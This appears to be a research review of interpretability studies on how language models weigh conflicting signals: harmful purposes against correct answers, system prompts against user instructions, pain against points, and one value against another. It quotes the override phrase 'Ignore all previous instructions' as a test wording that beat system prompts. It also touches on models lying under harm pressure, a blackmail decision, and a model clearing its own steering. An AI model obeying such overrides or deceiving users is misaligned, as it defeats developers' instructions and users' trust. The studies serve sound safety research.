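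Persuasion has a cleaner effect than a sign of harmful intent. In Llama-3, Sun and colleagues found that the decisive head's output falls into four well-separated clusters, one for each option. The output jumped from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's when persuasion succeeded, and stayed in the correct option's cluster when it failed. The effects may differ because a persuasive passage favours a particular option, which a harmful purpose does not.

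Chance-level accuracy is not conclusive, though. With two options, a model that always answers wrongly reveals the right answer, because the user can pick the other option. Answering at random hides it completely. Repeating the experiment with four options would help, since a model could then avoid the right answer without revealing it. It would also be useful to vary how harmful the purpose is and how well the model knows the answer. In the invented example, the options tie when refuse-and-redirect has an activity of 2.5, and a stronger correct-answer signal would raise that threshold. If the network combines the signals in this way, a mildly harmful purpose should change answers the model knows less well but not those it knows well.

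The same feature's behavior in other contexts fits the interference reading. Anthropic found that the refuse-and-redirect feature also interacts negatively with a feature for medical symptoms. When users describe symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, the model typically sends them to a doctor and attends little to the symptoms. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. Attending less to the troubling details may help the model write about something else in these replies, but a two-option question leaves nothing else to write about, so the same reduction could disrupt the selection of an answer.

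This also bears on whether the wrong answers are lies. Researchers use harm-pressure questions to test lie detectors, assuming that a model which answers correctly in harmless contexts and wrongly in a harmful one may be lying to prevent harm. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and warns that a model trained to say false things may be producing them as a conditioned reflex. The retained correct-answer features satisfy the belief part of that definition fairly well. But to give wrong answers as a strategy, the model would have to use the information about which option is right, and refuse-and-redirect barely interacts with that information.

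Some labels in this kind of data are also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues had another model check a harm-pressure dataset for Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the "lies" may be right answers to mislabelled questions. This is less of a concern for the Claude study, where the model's answers matched all 129 labels when there was no harmful statement.

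### What else the selecting heads do

At least one answer selection head is active outside multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the harm study describes more than a quirk of one test format. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined what one of these heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku does across ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to content that other features marked as relevant and copied that content to the position where the model was about to use it.

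Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is all one general function, but they are not fully convinced because they have examined only a handful of examples. If they are right, many kinds of pressure could affect the same scores, and a conflict over which part of the prompt to use could occur there on any topic. The head would then be a more general candidate for a weighing stage than anything specific to harm or to lettered options.

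Luger and colleagues' method explains the attention score between one pair of positions at a time, so it misses the competition between positions, which happens when the softmax compares them all at once. A head could follow a rule such as "read A if it is present, and otherwise B" just by giving A higher scores. The researchers say their work so far would not detect such rules.

### Choosing an option before finding its letter

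To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must pick an option and output its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their prompts contain no harmful purpose or other pressure, so the results show how selection works when nothing opposes it. Most of the probing used 2,365 four-option school science questions.

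Probes were trained to read the winning option at several positions after the list of options. At the line break that ends the list, the winning option became readable in the middle layers, before the model had reached the words "Answer: (". At those final words, it was hard to read until the late layers. This is consistent with how the letter appears late in the heads that retrieve answers when the user has given an opinion.

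Wong and colleagues tested whether the early signal represents a letter or an option by shuffling the letters and leaving the texts in their original order. They then applied the same probes without retraining them. At the end of the list, the probes could still identify the position of the right text but not its new letter. Near the answer, they could identify only the new letter. So the network first represents the right option by its place in the list and later connects it to a letter, a step researchers call binding.

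However, the early signal did not control the answer. Wong and colleagues took the part of the state that the probes read and replaced it with the corresponding part from a prompt with a different answer. This had a negligible effect at the end of the list and at the word "Answer", but at the opening bracket just before the letter, it was enough to restore the other prompt's answer.

Signals at the options had more influence than the signal at the end of the list. After each option, a probe could read a single coordinate that indicates whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues copied this coordinate from an original prompt into a version with two options' letters or texts swapped. When they matched the options by text, the right option received roughly the value it already had, and the original letter gained nothing. When they matched them by letter, a wrong option received the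 right option's value, which restored 75 to 87% of the original letter's lead in Llama and 38 to 45% in Qwen.

Wong and colleagues interpret this as a signal tied to the letter. A simpler reading is that the coordinate marks an option as correct and the network outputs the letter of whichever option has the mark. The correct-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also work this way, and Sun and colleagues' option coordinate plays a similar part. A head near the end of the prompt can compare these marks directly, so it doesn't need a winner stored earlier. The winner signal at the end of the list may be a by-product, or one of several copies. Changing it leaves the marks on the options in place, where later heads can still read them.

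A signal that has no influence on one answer may still control another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the colour green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. When they asked for the colour code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The second feature's influence depended on whether the later components that read it were relevant to the question. When a prompt has a harmful purpose, the correct-answer features likewise stay active but no longer reliably determine the answer. Copying Wong and colleagues' option marks between prompts with and without a harmful purpose would show how much of this comes from weaker marks and how much from the way the attention heads read them.

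## The system prompt against the user

In a chat system, the developer's instructions usually reach the model in a system prompt, a block of text before the user's first message. Developers generally want the system prompt to prevail when it conflicts with what the user writes, an ordering researchers call the instruction hierarchy. This conflict differs from the earlier ones because it is about which kind of reply to give, not which answer is correct.

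### Incompatible instructions in four conditions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. One pair asks for JSON (a data format) or plain English, another for bulleted or numbered lists, and a third for a reply that begins with "Hello" or "Greetings". Almost all concern form, so simple programs can check which instruction a reply followed. Each pair appears in four conditions:

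| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| A | an instruction | the task |
| B | no instruction | an instruction and the task |
| C | an instruction | the opposite instruction and the task |
| D | no instruction | both instructions and the task |

The two instructions in each pair swapped places, so each came from the system prompt in half of the conflicts and from the user in the other half. Condition C also combined five wordings of the system prompt with five of the user's message, ranging from a bare instruction to "Ignore all previous instructions." With 50 tasks, this came to 114,800 prompts for each of eight models.

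In conditions A and B, where the models received only one instruction, every model's compliance was above 0.94. In condition C, where the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96. Since the models can follow either instruction alone, the spread reflects how they handle the conflict.

Condition D controls for the order of the instructions by putting both in the user's message. A model might follow the user over the system prompt only because it favours whichever instruction comes second. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate at which each model followed the first instruction in condition D from the rate at which it followed the system prompt. The difference was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, about +0.2 for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B, and close to zero for two other Gemma models. It was −0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B,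 −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B.

A model that paid no attention to roles could still get a clearly negative score, because moving an instruction into the system prompt also puts it in a separate message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that this separation has an effect by itself. They tested 14 open models on pairs of conflicting lines, both in the user role. When the lines shared one message, 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When each line had its own message, the first line's share was 20 to 61 points lower. In gpt-oss-20b, the one model in both studies, it fell from 76% to 53%. The Llamas' scores may therefore reflect only this separation rather than any penalty from the system role, and gpt-oss-20b's +0.20 probably understates the effect of the system role.

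### Predicting which instruction wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the reply would follow. The best probe, at layer 26 of 32, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two outcomes, and chance is 0.5.

Any model that produces both outcomes must contain such a signal. Apart from the random choice of each token, the network's computation is deterministic, so if one prompt reliably leads to JSON and another to plain English, their activations must differ somewhere. For "Hello" and "Greetings", they must differ at the last prompt token by the final layer, because the model computes the first word of its response only from the final-layer activation at that token. Layer 26 is late enough that the probe may partly be detecting a first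 word that is already encoded for output.

Chance is also too low a baseline, because the system prompt wins much more often for some pairs of instructions than for others, and a classifier can predict many outcomes without using the model's activations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained such a classifier on the identity of the pair, the two prompt styles, and which instruction was in the system prompt. It reached 0.80, so the activations add 17 points over these surface features, compared with 47 over chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.95 and the classifier 0.75, and in gpt-oss-20b, they reached 0.93 and 0.77.

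Even 0.80 may be too low a baseline, because this classifier only adds up separate weights for each feature. Suppose a model always writes plain English rather than JSON and bullets rather than numbers, regardless of who asks for which. It then follows the system prompt on the first pair when the system prompt asks for plain English, and on the second when it asks for bullets. A table of outcomes for each pair in each direction would predict every result, although the model never compares the system's authority with the user's. The classifier cannot represent this table, because it has only one weight for direction across all 41 pairs. A fairer baseline would include a weight for each combination of pair and direction.

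Two results from Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b support this concern. Probes were also accurate when Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained and tested them at the end of the system prompt. That position can't attend to the user's message, which comes later, so its activations can't reflect a comparison of the two instructions. When they trained a probe on one category of instruction and tested it on another, its average accuracy was 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss. If one variable recorded "the system wins" for every kind of instruction, the probes should have transferred much better.

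### How accurate probes can point in different directions

The study compared three kinds of probe on Llama. The first, which uses the difference in means (the vector from the average activation when the user wins to the average when the system wins), reached 0.81. A logistic regression reached 0.92. The best probe, at 0.97, was a difference in means corrected for how much the activations vary in each direction.

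These probes pointed in very different directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over layers, the cosine was 0.02 between the plain and corrected differences in means, 0.07 between the plain difference and the logistic regression, and 0.30 between the corrected difference and the logistic regression.

An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for each outcome, the first coordinate varies widely, with a standard deviation of 4, while the second hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the system wins instead of the user, the average of the first rises by 7 and that of the second by 0.4. The correction divides each difference by the coordinate's variance (the square of its standard deviation):

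difference in means = (7, 0.4)

corrected difference = (7 / 16, 0.4 / 0.01) ≈ (0.44, 40)

If both coordinates follow independent normal distributions, the first direction predicts the winner 81% of the time and the second 98.5% of the time, yet the cosine between the two directions is only 0.07. Relying on the low-noise second coordinate makes the classifier more accurate, because a small shift there is better evidence than a large shift in a noisy coordinate.

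Neither accuracy shows which coordinate the later layers use. If they use the first, the more accurate probe gives a poor steering direction. A push of length 7 along it changes the first coordinate by only 0.08 but moves the second by 70 standard deviations, far outside its normal range, which could easily make the text incoherent.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found this failure in real networks. They studied probes that predict a number by linear regression. Along each principal component (one of a set of uncorrelated directions of variation), such a probe has the weight:

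weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ / n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. If λ is zero, a direction with almost no variance can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. In a toy transformer, the unpenalised probe was the most accurate, but it lay at 89.8° to the direction that Emneby and colleagues had trained for its effect on the output. Intervening along the probe's direction barely changed the output. In Llama-2-7B, the same researchers moved the coordinate for birth year from one person to another. The unpenalised probe brought the model's prediction no closer to the second person's decade than it was without intervention, while a penalised probe roughly halved the error.

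Balp-Straffon and colleagues' corrected difference had a similar safeguard, but the constant it added to the variances was only one millionth, so it was close to the unpenalised case.

### Steering towards the system prompt

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering in Llama-3.1-8B with four pairs of conflicting instructions: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". They ran each pair both ways round, giving eight test cells of 96 prompts. Without steering, 13.2% of coherent replies followed the system prompt.

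They trained a separate logistic regression for each pair at layer 12 and averaged the four directions. Adding this average to the activations at a strength of 7 raised compliance to 0.530. At a strength of 5, the individual directions reached between 0.11 and 0.26, compared with 0.395 for their average. Averaging may help because it keeps what the directions share and weakens what is specific to one pair. The corrected difference in means separated the outcomes best at this layer, but steering with it reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

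The comparison left out an obvious candidate, the plain difference in means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had proposed both versions, with the correction for classifying statements and the plain difference as the feature's direction. In Llama-2-13B, adding the plain difference moved false statements 77% of the way towards the model's usual response to true ones. Adding the direction from a logistic regression trained on the same statements about cities moved them only 13% of the way, although the two probes had similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%. So the 0.156 result is evidence against steering with the corrected vector, but the plain one might have worked better.

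*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split among the features a probe relies on. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while ablating features the probe shared with the model often changed the model's output. Steering with a signal that predicts the outcome can also fail in much less artificial conflicts, as it did in an attempt to change a blackmail decision.

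For their compliance figures, Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted only replies that passed a rule-based quality check, which excludes broken text as the fourth test requires. Otherwise, a model that repeats one phrase forever would pass a check for "no JSON". In one steering setting, the programs scored 27.6% of replies as following the system prompt, although 98.3% were repetition loops.

The programs can also misclassify fluent replies. In one example, the system prompt asked for the present tense, while the user asked for advice on saving money, written in the past tense. At a strength of 5, the reply began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The program classed this as present tense because it found no past-tense verbs.

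Excluding replies also affects the average. Six of the eight cells rose above 0.65, and based on the individual figures reported, the average across all eight is at least 0.59. The overall figure, which pools the coherent replies, is only 0.530, so the quality check must have removed more replies from the cells where steering worked than from those where it failed.

Compliance did not change in two cells. In one, the system prompt asked for JSON and the user for plain English, and in the other, the system prompt asked for the past tense and the user for the present. With the roles reversed, compliance reached 0.85 and 0.95. A direction that pushes the model towards plain English and away from the past tense, whoever asks, would produce this pattern. The list and greeting conflicts are better evidence that the direction controls the system prompt's authority, because steering worked whichever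 of the two instructions was in the system prompt.

This direction meets part of the fourth test, but the study compared it only with other probe directions, not random ones. The 25 combinations of prompt styles could be used for the third test, since they vary the force of each instruction separately. Llama-3.1-8B is a poor model for this because more forceful system prompts hardly affected it, while "Ignore all previous instructions" cut its compliance to 2% or less. But gpt-oss-20b followed an authoritative system prompt 27 percentage points more often than a bare one. If its outcome signal combines the two instructions, the signal should shift with the wording of either.

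### System authority and social authority

An earlier study, Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025), compared this conflict with appeals to social authority. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120,000 prompts about things such as the reply's language or length. In some, the system prompt conflicted with the user's message. In others, the user's message contained both instructions, with one from a CEO and the other from an intern, or with one backed by a scientific journal or a majority.

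Probes that predicted which instruction the model would follow scored above 0.89 on a measure like AUROC in all these cases, and performance levelled off around layer 10. The probe directions for the three kinds of social authority were similar to one another but nearly orthogonal to the direction for conflicts between system and user. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in distinct subspaces.

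A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this, since probes trained on the same conflict can also be almost at right angles. The resemblance among the social probes is more informative, because Zeng trained all the probes the same way. But the social prompts share a layout, with both instructions in one message, so the probes may be distinguishing layouts rather than kinds of authority. A more direct test would be whether a probe trained on one kind of conflict predicts outcomes in the other.

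Zeng also added up how much each instruction contributed, through the attention heads, to the logit of the reply's first token. The system prompt contributed at least as much as the user's instruction in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. In 25.6% of the system–user prompts, the two contributions had opposite signs, which Zeng calls conflict detection. A network that only adds contributions together would also show opposite signs, without any component that detects a conflict.

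Zeng tried to make the model defer to the system prompt as it defers to a majority, steering it with the average activation for majority–minority conflicts minus the average for system–user conflicts. When the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times and the user asked for it fewer than twice, the steered reply contained it 20 times. When the instructions were swapped, the reply was a garbled loop containing it 339 times. The vector apparently promoted one style of reply regardless of who asked for it, much as Balp-Straffon and colleagues' direction may have done for JSON and tense. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related limit. Activations in the residual stream distinguished compliance from factual agreement, but adding a direction could not target one without affecting the other.

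A later method instead rescales the vectors that attention heads copy from each instruction. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, selected the heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the first token than the system's did. They multiplied the vectors from the system's instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's by 0.25. In the simplest setting, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%.

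This method has a much stronger effect than the direction at layer 12, but it provides little evidence about a weighing stage. It strengthens one signal and weakens the other before anything combines them, which would work in an additive network as well as in a combining one. The result also doesn't show that a few heads are decisive, because applying the change to every head gave 83.9%, with somewhat more repetitive text.

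### Where an instruction takes effect

An instruction could change how the model reads the rest of the prompt, or only how it writes the reply. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They gave Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 models five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario plausible. They then used probes to try to read the correct judgement from the tokens of the text being judged, to represent processing, and from the tokens of the answer, to represent production.

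Waldis and colleagues placed the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples. Across these versions, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 points either way on the text and 2.2 on the answer. The information in the answer tokens had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the models' performance, compared with −0.15 for the text.

Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction. Accuracy fell by 4 points when they blocked it only for the text's tokens, and by 58 when they blocked it for all later tokens. The larger drop exaggerates the difference, because the instruction also told the models to answer only "yes" or "no". Accuracy had been about 66%, so the block left it near 8%, far below what guessing would achieve. Most replies had probably stopped being a plain yes or no, a confound the researchers acknowledge. The 4-point drop is firmer evidence,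 as is the accuracy of about 63% when the instruction came last and the text's tokens could not attend to it.

Each of these prompts contained only one instruction. If the finding also holds when instructions conflict, the system prompt and the user's instructions compete mainly where the model produces its reply, and changing how the model reads the task should have little effect.

That competition may also happen more than once, because each new token requires another pass through the network. The model chooses between "Hello" and "Greetings" only at the first word, but it has to choose a tense at every verb. In one of Zeng's examples without steering, the system prompt required English only and the user asked for French only. The reply began in French and later switched to English. A probe at the last prompt token covers only the first of these passes, whereas Balp-Straffon and colleagues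 steered the model throughout its reply. Their success therefore doesn't show that the model had resolved the conflict before it began to write.

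## Trade-offs between points and pain, and between values

In most of the conflicts so far, one side wins outright. The reply is in JSON or plain English, and the answer is the user's or the model's own. If a network weighs a harm against a benefit, its choice should also depend on how large each one is. A small harm should leave the choice unchanged, a large one should reverse it, and a bigger benefit should raise the amount of harm needed to reverse it. Some researchers have looked for this pattern inside models, first in a game that sets points against pain, then in requests that set one value against another.

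### A game with a painful option

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game from experiments on how much discomfort animals will accept for better food. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to maximise them. Two versions add pain or pleasure, which exist only as text in the prompt. In the pain version, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", and the prompt gives the pain's strength as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the pleasure version, choosing 2 brings pleasure.

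Without either clause, all nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs. With pain on the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and mostly chose another option above some threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra step of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

An additive network would show such a threshold too. If the extra point gives option 3 a lead of 3 logits and each step of pain reduces that lead by 0.5, the choice switches at a pain level of 6.

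### Looking for the trade-off in Gemma

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, took the game inside Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 42 layers. They first checked how it plays. The table counts its clear replies:

| Prompt | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Pain on 3, in numbers | 494 | 0 | 498 |
| Pain on 3, in words | 393 | 2 | 399 |
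| Pleasure on 2, in numbers | 486 | 4 | 497 |
| Pleasure on 2, in words | 1 | 397 | 400 |

Gemma gave up the extra point as reliably to avoid a pain of 1 as to avoid a pain of 10. With pleasure, its choices depended heavily on whether the prompt used numbers or words, but hardly at all on the intensity. So Gemma makes no graded trade-off in this game for an internal variable to explain. Command R+, whose weights are also public, would have been a better subject.

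Linear probes at the last token separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly (AUROC 1.00) from the first or second layer. At the best layers, probes also explained 64 to 83% of the variation in stated intensity. But Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts. There were only 36 different prompts, made from ten numbers and eight phrases for each of pain and pleasure, while each activation has thousands of coordinates. With that many coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups of so few prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on new prompts would not be surprising either, because every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and a single attention layer can carry that information to the last position.

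Bianco and Shiller trained a baseline classifier on counts of words and word pairs to see how well the wording alone distinguishes the prompts. It originally scored 0.259, meaning that it mostly ranked the prompts the wrong way round, and reversing that score gives 0.741. A working classifier of this kind should be perfect here, since it only has to count the word "pain". The low score probably reflects a problem with how they fitted or scored the baseline, so the gap between 0.741 and 1.00 is weak evidence that Gemma's activations contain more than the wording does.

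### What steering and swapping changed

Bianco and Shiller steered the model with the average activation on pleasure prompts minus the average on pain prompts. They measured the margin by which the model favours 2 over 3, which was 1.25 without steering. At the last token after layer 15, adding 200 units of this direction raised the margin to 2.19, and subtracting 200 lowered it to −0.31. Between −2 and 2 units, the margin stayed flat. The direction that the output step uses to separate "2" from "3" changed the margin by about 0.41 per unit at the same place, so the measurement could detect small changes.

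The experiment didn't test random directions, so we don't know whether a 200-unit push along one would have had as large an effect. At layer 13, the effect had the opposite sign.

It is also unclear which choice the steering should have favoured. Pain on 3 and pleasure on 2 are both reasons to choose 2. In a pain prompt, steering from pain towards pleasure should make 3 more attractive, yet at layer 15 steering towards pleasure favoured 2. A simpler explanation is that the direction may partly encode which digit the clause mentions, because the pleasure clause always mentions 2 and the pain clause always mentions 3. Steering towards pleasure would then favour 2 regardless of how the network represents pain. Computing the direction from prompts that attach pain to 2 and pleasure to 3 would test this.

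Bianco and Shiller conclude that the influence is concentrated in late attention outputs, especially at layer 14, where it is spread over several heads. But "late" here means late among the 16 layers they examined, and the last of these, layer 15, is little more than a third of the way through the network. In Gemma 2 9B, Chen and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions became readable only after layer 27. The digits may also compete in layers that Bianco and Shiller did not examine.

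Steering the attention output at layer 14 had a larger effect than steering the residual stream at layer 15 (up to 2.19 against 1.56). But each site had its own steering direction, and the attention output is added directly to the residual stream. The difference may therefore come from a more effective direction rather than a more important site.

Swapping gives no better support. Replacing the whole state at the last token after layer 15 with the average pain or pleasure state left the margin at exactly 1.25, while removing only the coordinate along the steering direction lowered it to 1.125. The swap's null result is hard to interpret because both kinds of prompt seem to have had the same margin, so there would be no difference to transfer. A margin of 1.25 implies that the model chooses 2 over 3 only 78% of the time, but in the screening it never chose 3 when the prompt gave pain as a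 number. The internal measurements may therefore not have reproduced the behaviour they were meant to explain.

At layer 14, swapping either of two individual heads produced a difference of 0.063 between pleasure and pain, and swapping all the heads produced a difference of 0.188. Nearly all the margins in the study are multiples of 1/16 (0.0625), so these differences are one step and three steps. The steps probably come from low-precision arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. Removing one of the two heads raised the margin by one step, while removing all the heads lowered it by one. Without uncertainty intervals, these results are not enough to establish which heads matter or that the effect is spread among them.

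Two modest findings hold up. Information about pain, pleasure and rough intensity is present at the last token, and very large pushes along one direction shift the margin by one or two logits. Bianco and Shiller draw no conclusion about whether Gemma feels anything, and they note that learned associations between the words and suitable choices could explain all of their results.

### Good and bad places

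A test that doesn't depend on the words "pain" and "pleasure" would be more informative. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) moved away from using those words directly, and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) removed every visible sign of a good or bad state.

In Berg and Kaiser's main experiment, a model writes six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then run the same text through the network again, adding a direction for valence (how good or bad a state is) while it processes the passages about one zone. They derived this direction from passages about states such as contentment and dread. Finally, they switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it wants to continue in. The text is identical in every condition, so any effect must come through the keys and values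 that the attention heads stored for the earlier tokens.

In five of the seven open models, positive steering made the model favour the zone, negative steering made it favour the other one, and larger doses had larger effects. Random directions of equal size and directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had much smaller effects, centred near zero. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. These controls make the result far better evidence for the fourth test than the steering in Gemma is.

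The valence seems to attach to the zone rather than to a record of the model's own state. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them moved the model's choice about as much, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The model also predicted that Sam, who had visited neither zone, would prefer the positively steered one. The valence resembles the marks on multiple-choice options, which later heads can compare when the model selects an answer.

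However, nothing in the experiment competes with the valence. To create a trade-off, researchers could, for instance, award extra points for choosing the zone with negative steering. They could then vary the points and the steering dose independently, as the third test requires, and look for a variable that responds to both.

In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. When the same model had a tool for clearing any steering, it used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and about 7% under random steering. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies these states.

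### One formula for many values

A request can also set one value against another. Someone may ask how to knock down a wasp nest by themselves, or want a five-star review for a café they have never visited. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested whether such conflicts share internal structure. Their method gives each value a set of weights, called its loading, and predicts how a conflict between values i and j will turn out from the difference between their loadings:

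m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j)ᵀ A h

Here h is the activation, rescaled so that its coordinates are comparable. The rows of A are a few directions shared by all the conflicts, and λ_i is the loading of value i. A positive margin m_ij predicts that the reply will favour value i. Che and Wu mostly use the simplest version, in which A has one row, so the product Ah (written z) and each loading are single numbers.

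For example, suppose that the activation has two coordinates, h = (2, 1), and that A = (0.6, 0.8). Then z = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Researchers have labelled replies for two conflicts, honesty against helpfulness and privacy against helpfulness, and the directions fitted to them have components of 0.6 and 0.3 along A. Loadings of 0.3 for honesty, 0 for privacy and −0.3 for helpfulness reproduce both differences. They also give a prediction for honesty against privacy, for which there are no labels:

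| Conflict | Difference in loadings | Margin when z = 2 | Margin when z = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty against helpfulness | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Privacy against helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Honesty against privacy | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The outcome of every conflict reverses when z changes sign, so the loadings are not a fixed ranking of the values. The margins add up (1.2 = 0.6 + 0.6), but the formula guarantees this however the network works.

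### Predicting and steering the outcome

Che and Wu wrote 379 requests covering sixteen pairs of values. In the main tests, they ran each request with a system prompt that gave one value priority, and again with the priority reversed. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each reply preserved each value, and the outcome was the difference between the two scores. To test the formula on a pair, they fitted the axis and loadings to the other pairs only. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average AUROC on held-out pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81.

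These AUROCs come from activations averaged over the whole reply, so they can't show whether there is a weighing stage before the response. They also depend less on the loadings than the formula suggests. AUROC measures only whether scores are in the right order, and multiplying every score for a pair by the same positive number doesn't change the order. With a single axis, the difference in loadings can therefore affect a pair's AUROC only through its sign, and the rest of the prediction comes from z. The result is good evidence for one shared axis but weak evidence that the network represents ten separate values along it.

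Prediction from the prompt alone is more relevant to a weighing stage. A classifier that used activations at the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88 in three Qwen2.5 models, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for one that used the prompt's words. This test covered only three pairs, and Che and Wu used labels from the pair being tested. When the prompt contained no rule about priority, AUROC was 0.73 to 0.79 for the activations and 0.47 to 0.54 for the words.

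So the state before the reply contains information about the outcome that word counts miss. But word counts are a weak baseline. When the system prompt prioritised one value, the text classifier did about as well as a rule based only on which value that was. A language model given the same requests would be a fairer comparison, because it could assess how dangerous or dishonest each one is.

Che and Wu tested steering in Qwen2.5-7B on requests without a priority rule. At layer 12, they fixed the activation's coordinate along a chosen direction at a high or low value for every prompt and reply token. They report the difference in average outcome between the two settings, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions composed from other pairs produced an average difference of 42.8 points over eight pairs, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions. The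 text remained fairly coherent, scoring an average of 85 out of 100 at the high setting, compared with 88 for random directions. They tested only one random direction per pair, and some of these caused large changes, so the average of 3.2 understates how much a random direction can change the outcome.

A direction taken from one conflict often worked on another, with a swing of more than 10 points in 86% of 90 such combinations. One shared axis worked about as well as each pair's own direction, at 52.1 against 50.4. Qwen seems to have a general direction that runs from doing what the user wants to holding back for the sake of some other value. Removing a refusal direction left most of the predictive signal in place, so this general direction is more than a tendency to refuse.

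### Why protective values are harder to order

The method is weaker when a request sets one protective value against another, such as honesty or fairness against privacy. A general contrast between helping and holding back would explain this, because protective values lie towards the same end of that contrast. Conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy had components of 0.33 to 0.65 along the shared axis, while conflicts between protective values had components with magnitudes of only 0.00 to 0.32.

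When two loadings are close, it is easy to estimate their order wrongly. In the example, the fitted loading for privacy is 0.3 above that for helpfulness, and the loading for honesty is 0.6 above it. If the difference for privacy had been 0.7, privacy would still rank above helpfulness, but it would also rank above honesty, and all the predictions for honesty against privacy would reverse.

In an earlier set of ten pairs, only one conflict involved privacy, so privacy's loading depended on a single estimate. When Che and Wu resampled the requests in that set, honesty and privacy came out in the wrong order 88% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B and 85% in Mistral 7B. Adding six conflicts between protective values improved the result.

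More data will not help if the relevant signal lies off the shared axis. In Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, the direction for fairness against privacy was almost at right angles to that axis, so the coordinate z contains hardly any information about that conflict, and measuring it would require another axis. The labels are also poorer for conflicts involving protective values. In the Qwen models, the judge found a clear winner in 46% of these replies, compared with 81% for the original ten pairs.

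### A margin the researchers compute

Researchers do the subtraction in the formula outside the network. They specify which two values conflict, look up their loadings, and multiply the difference by z. The network may never compute a score for honesty, a score for privacy or the difference between them. It might only have a coordinate for how accommodating the reply will be, which many separate signals raise or lower. The probe in the additive network had the same problem, because the probe itself combined a and b.

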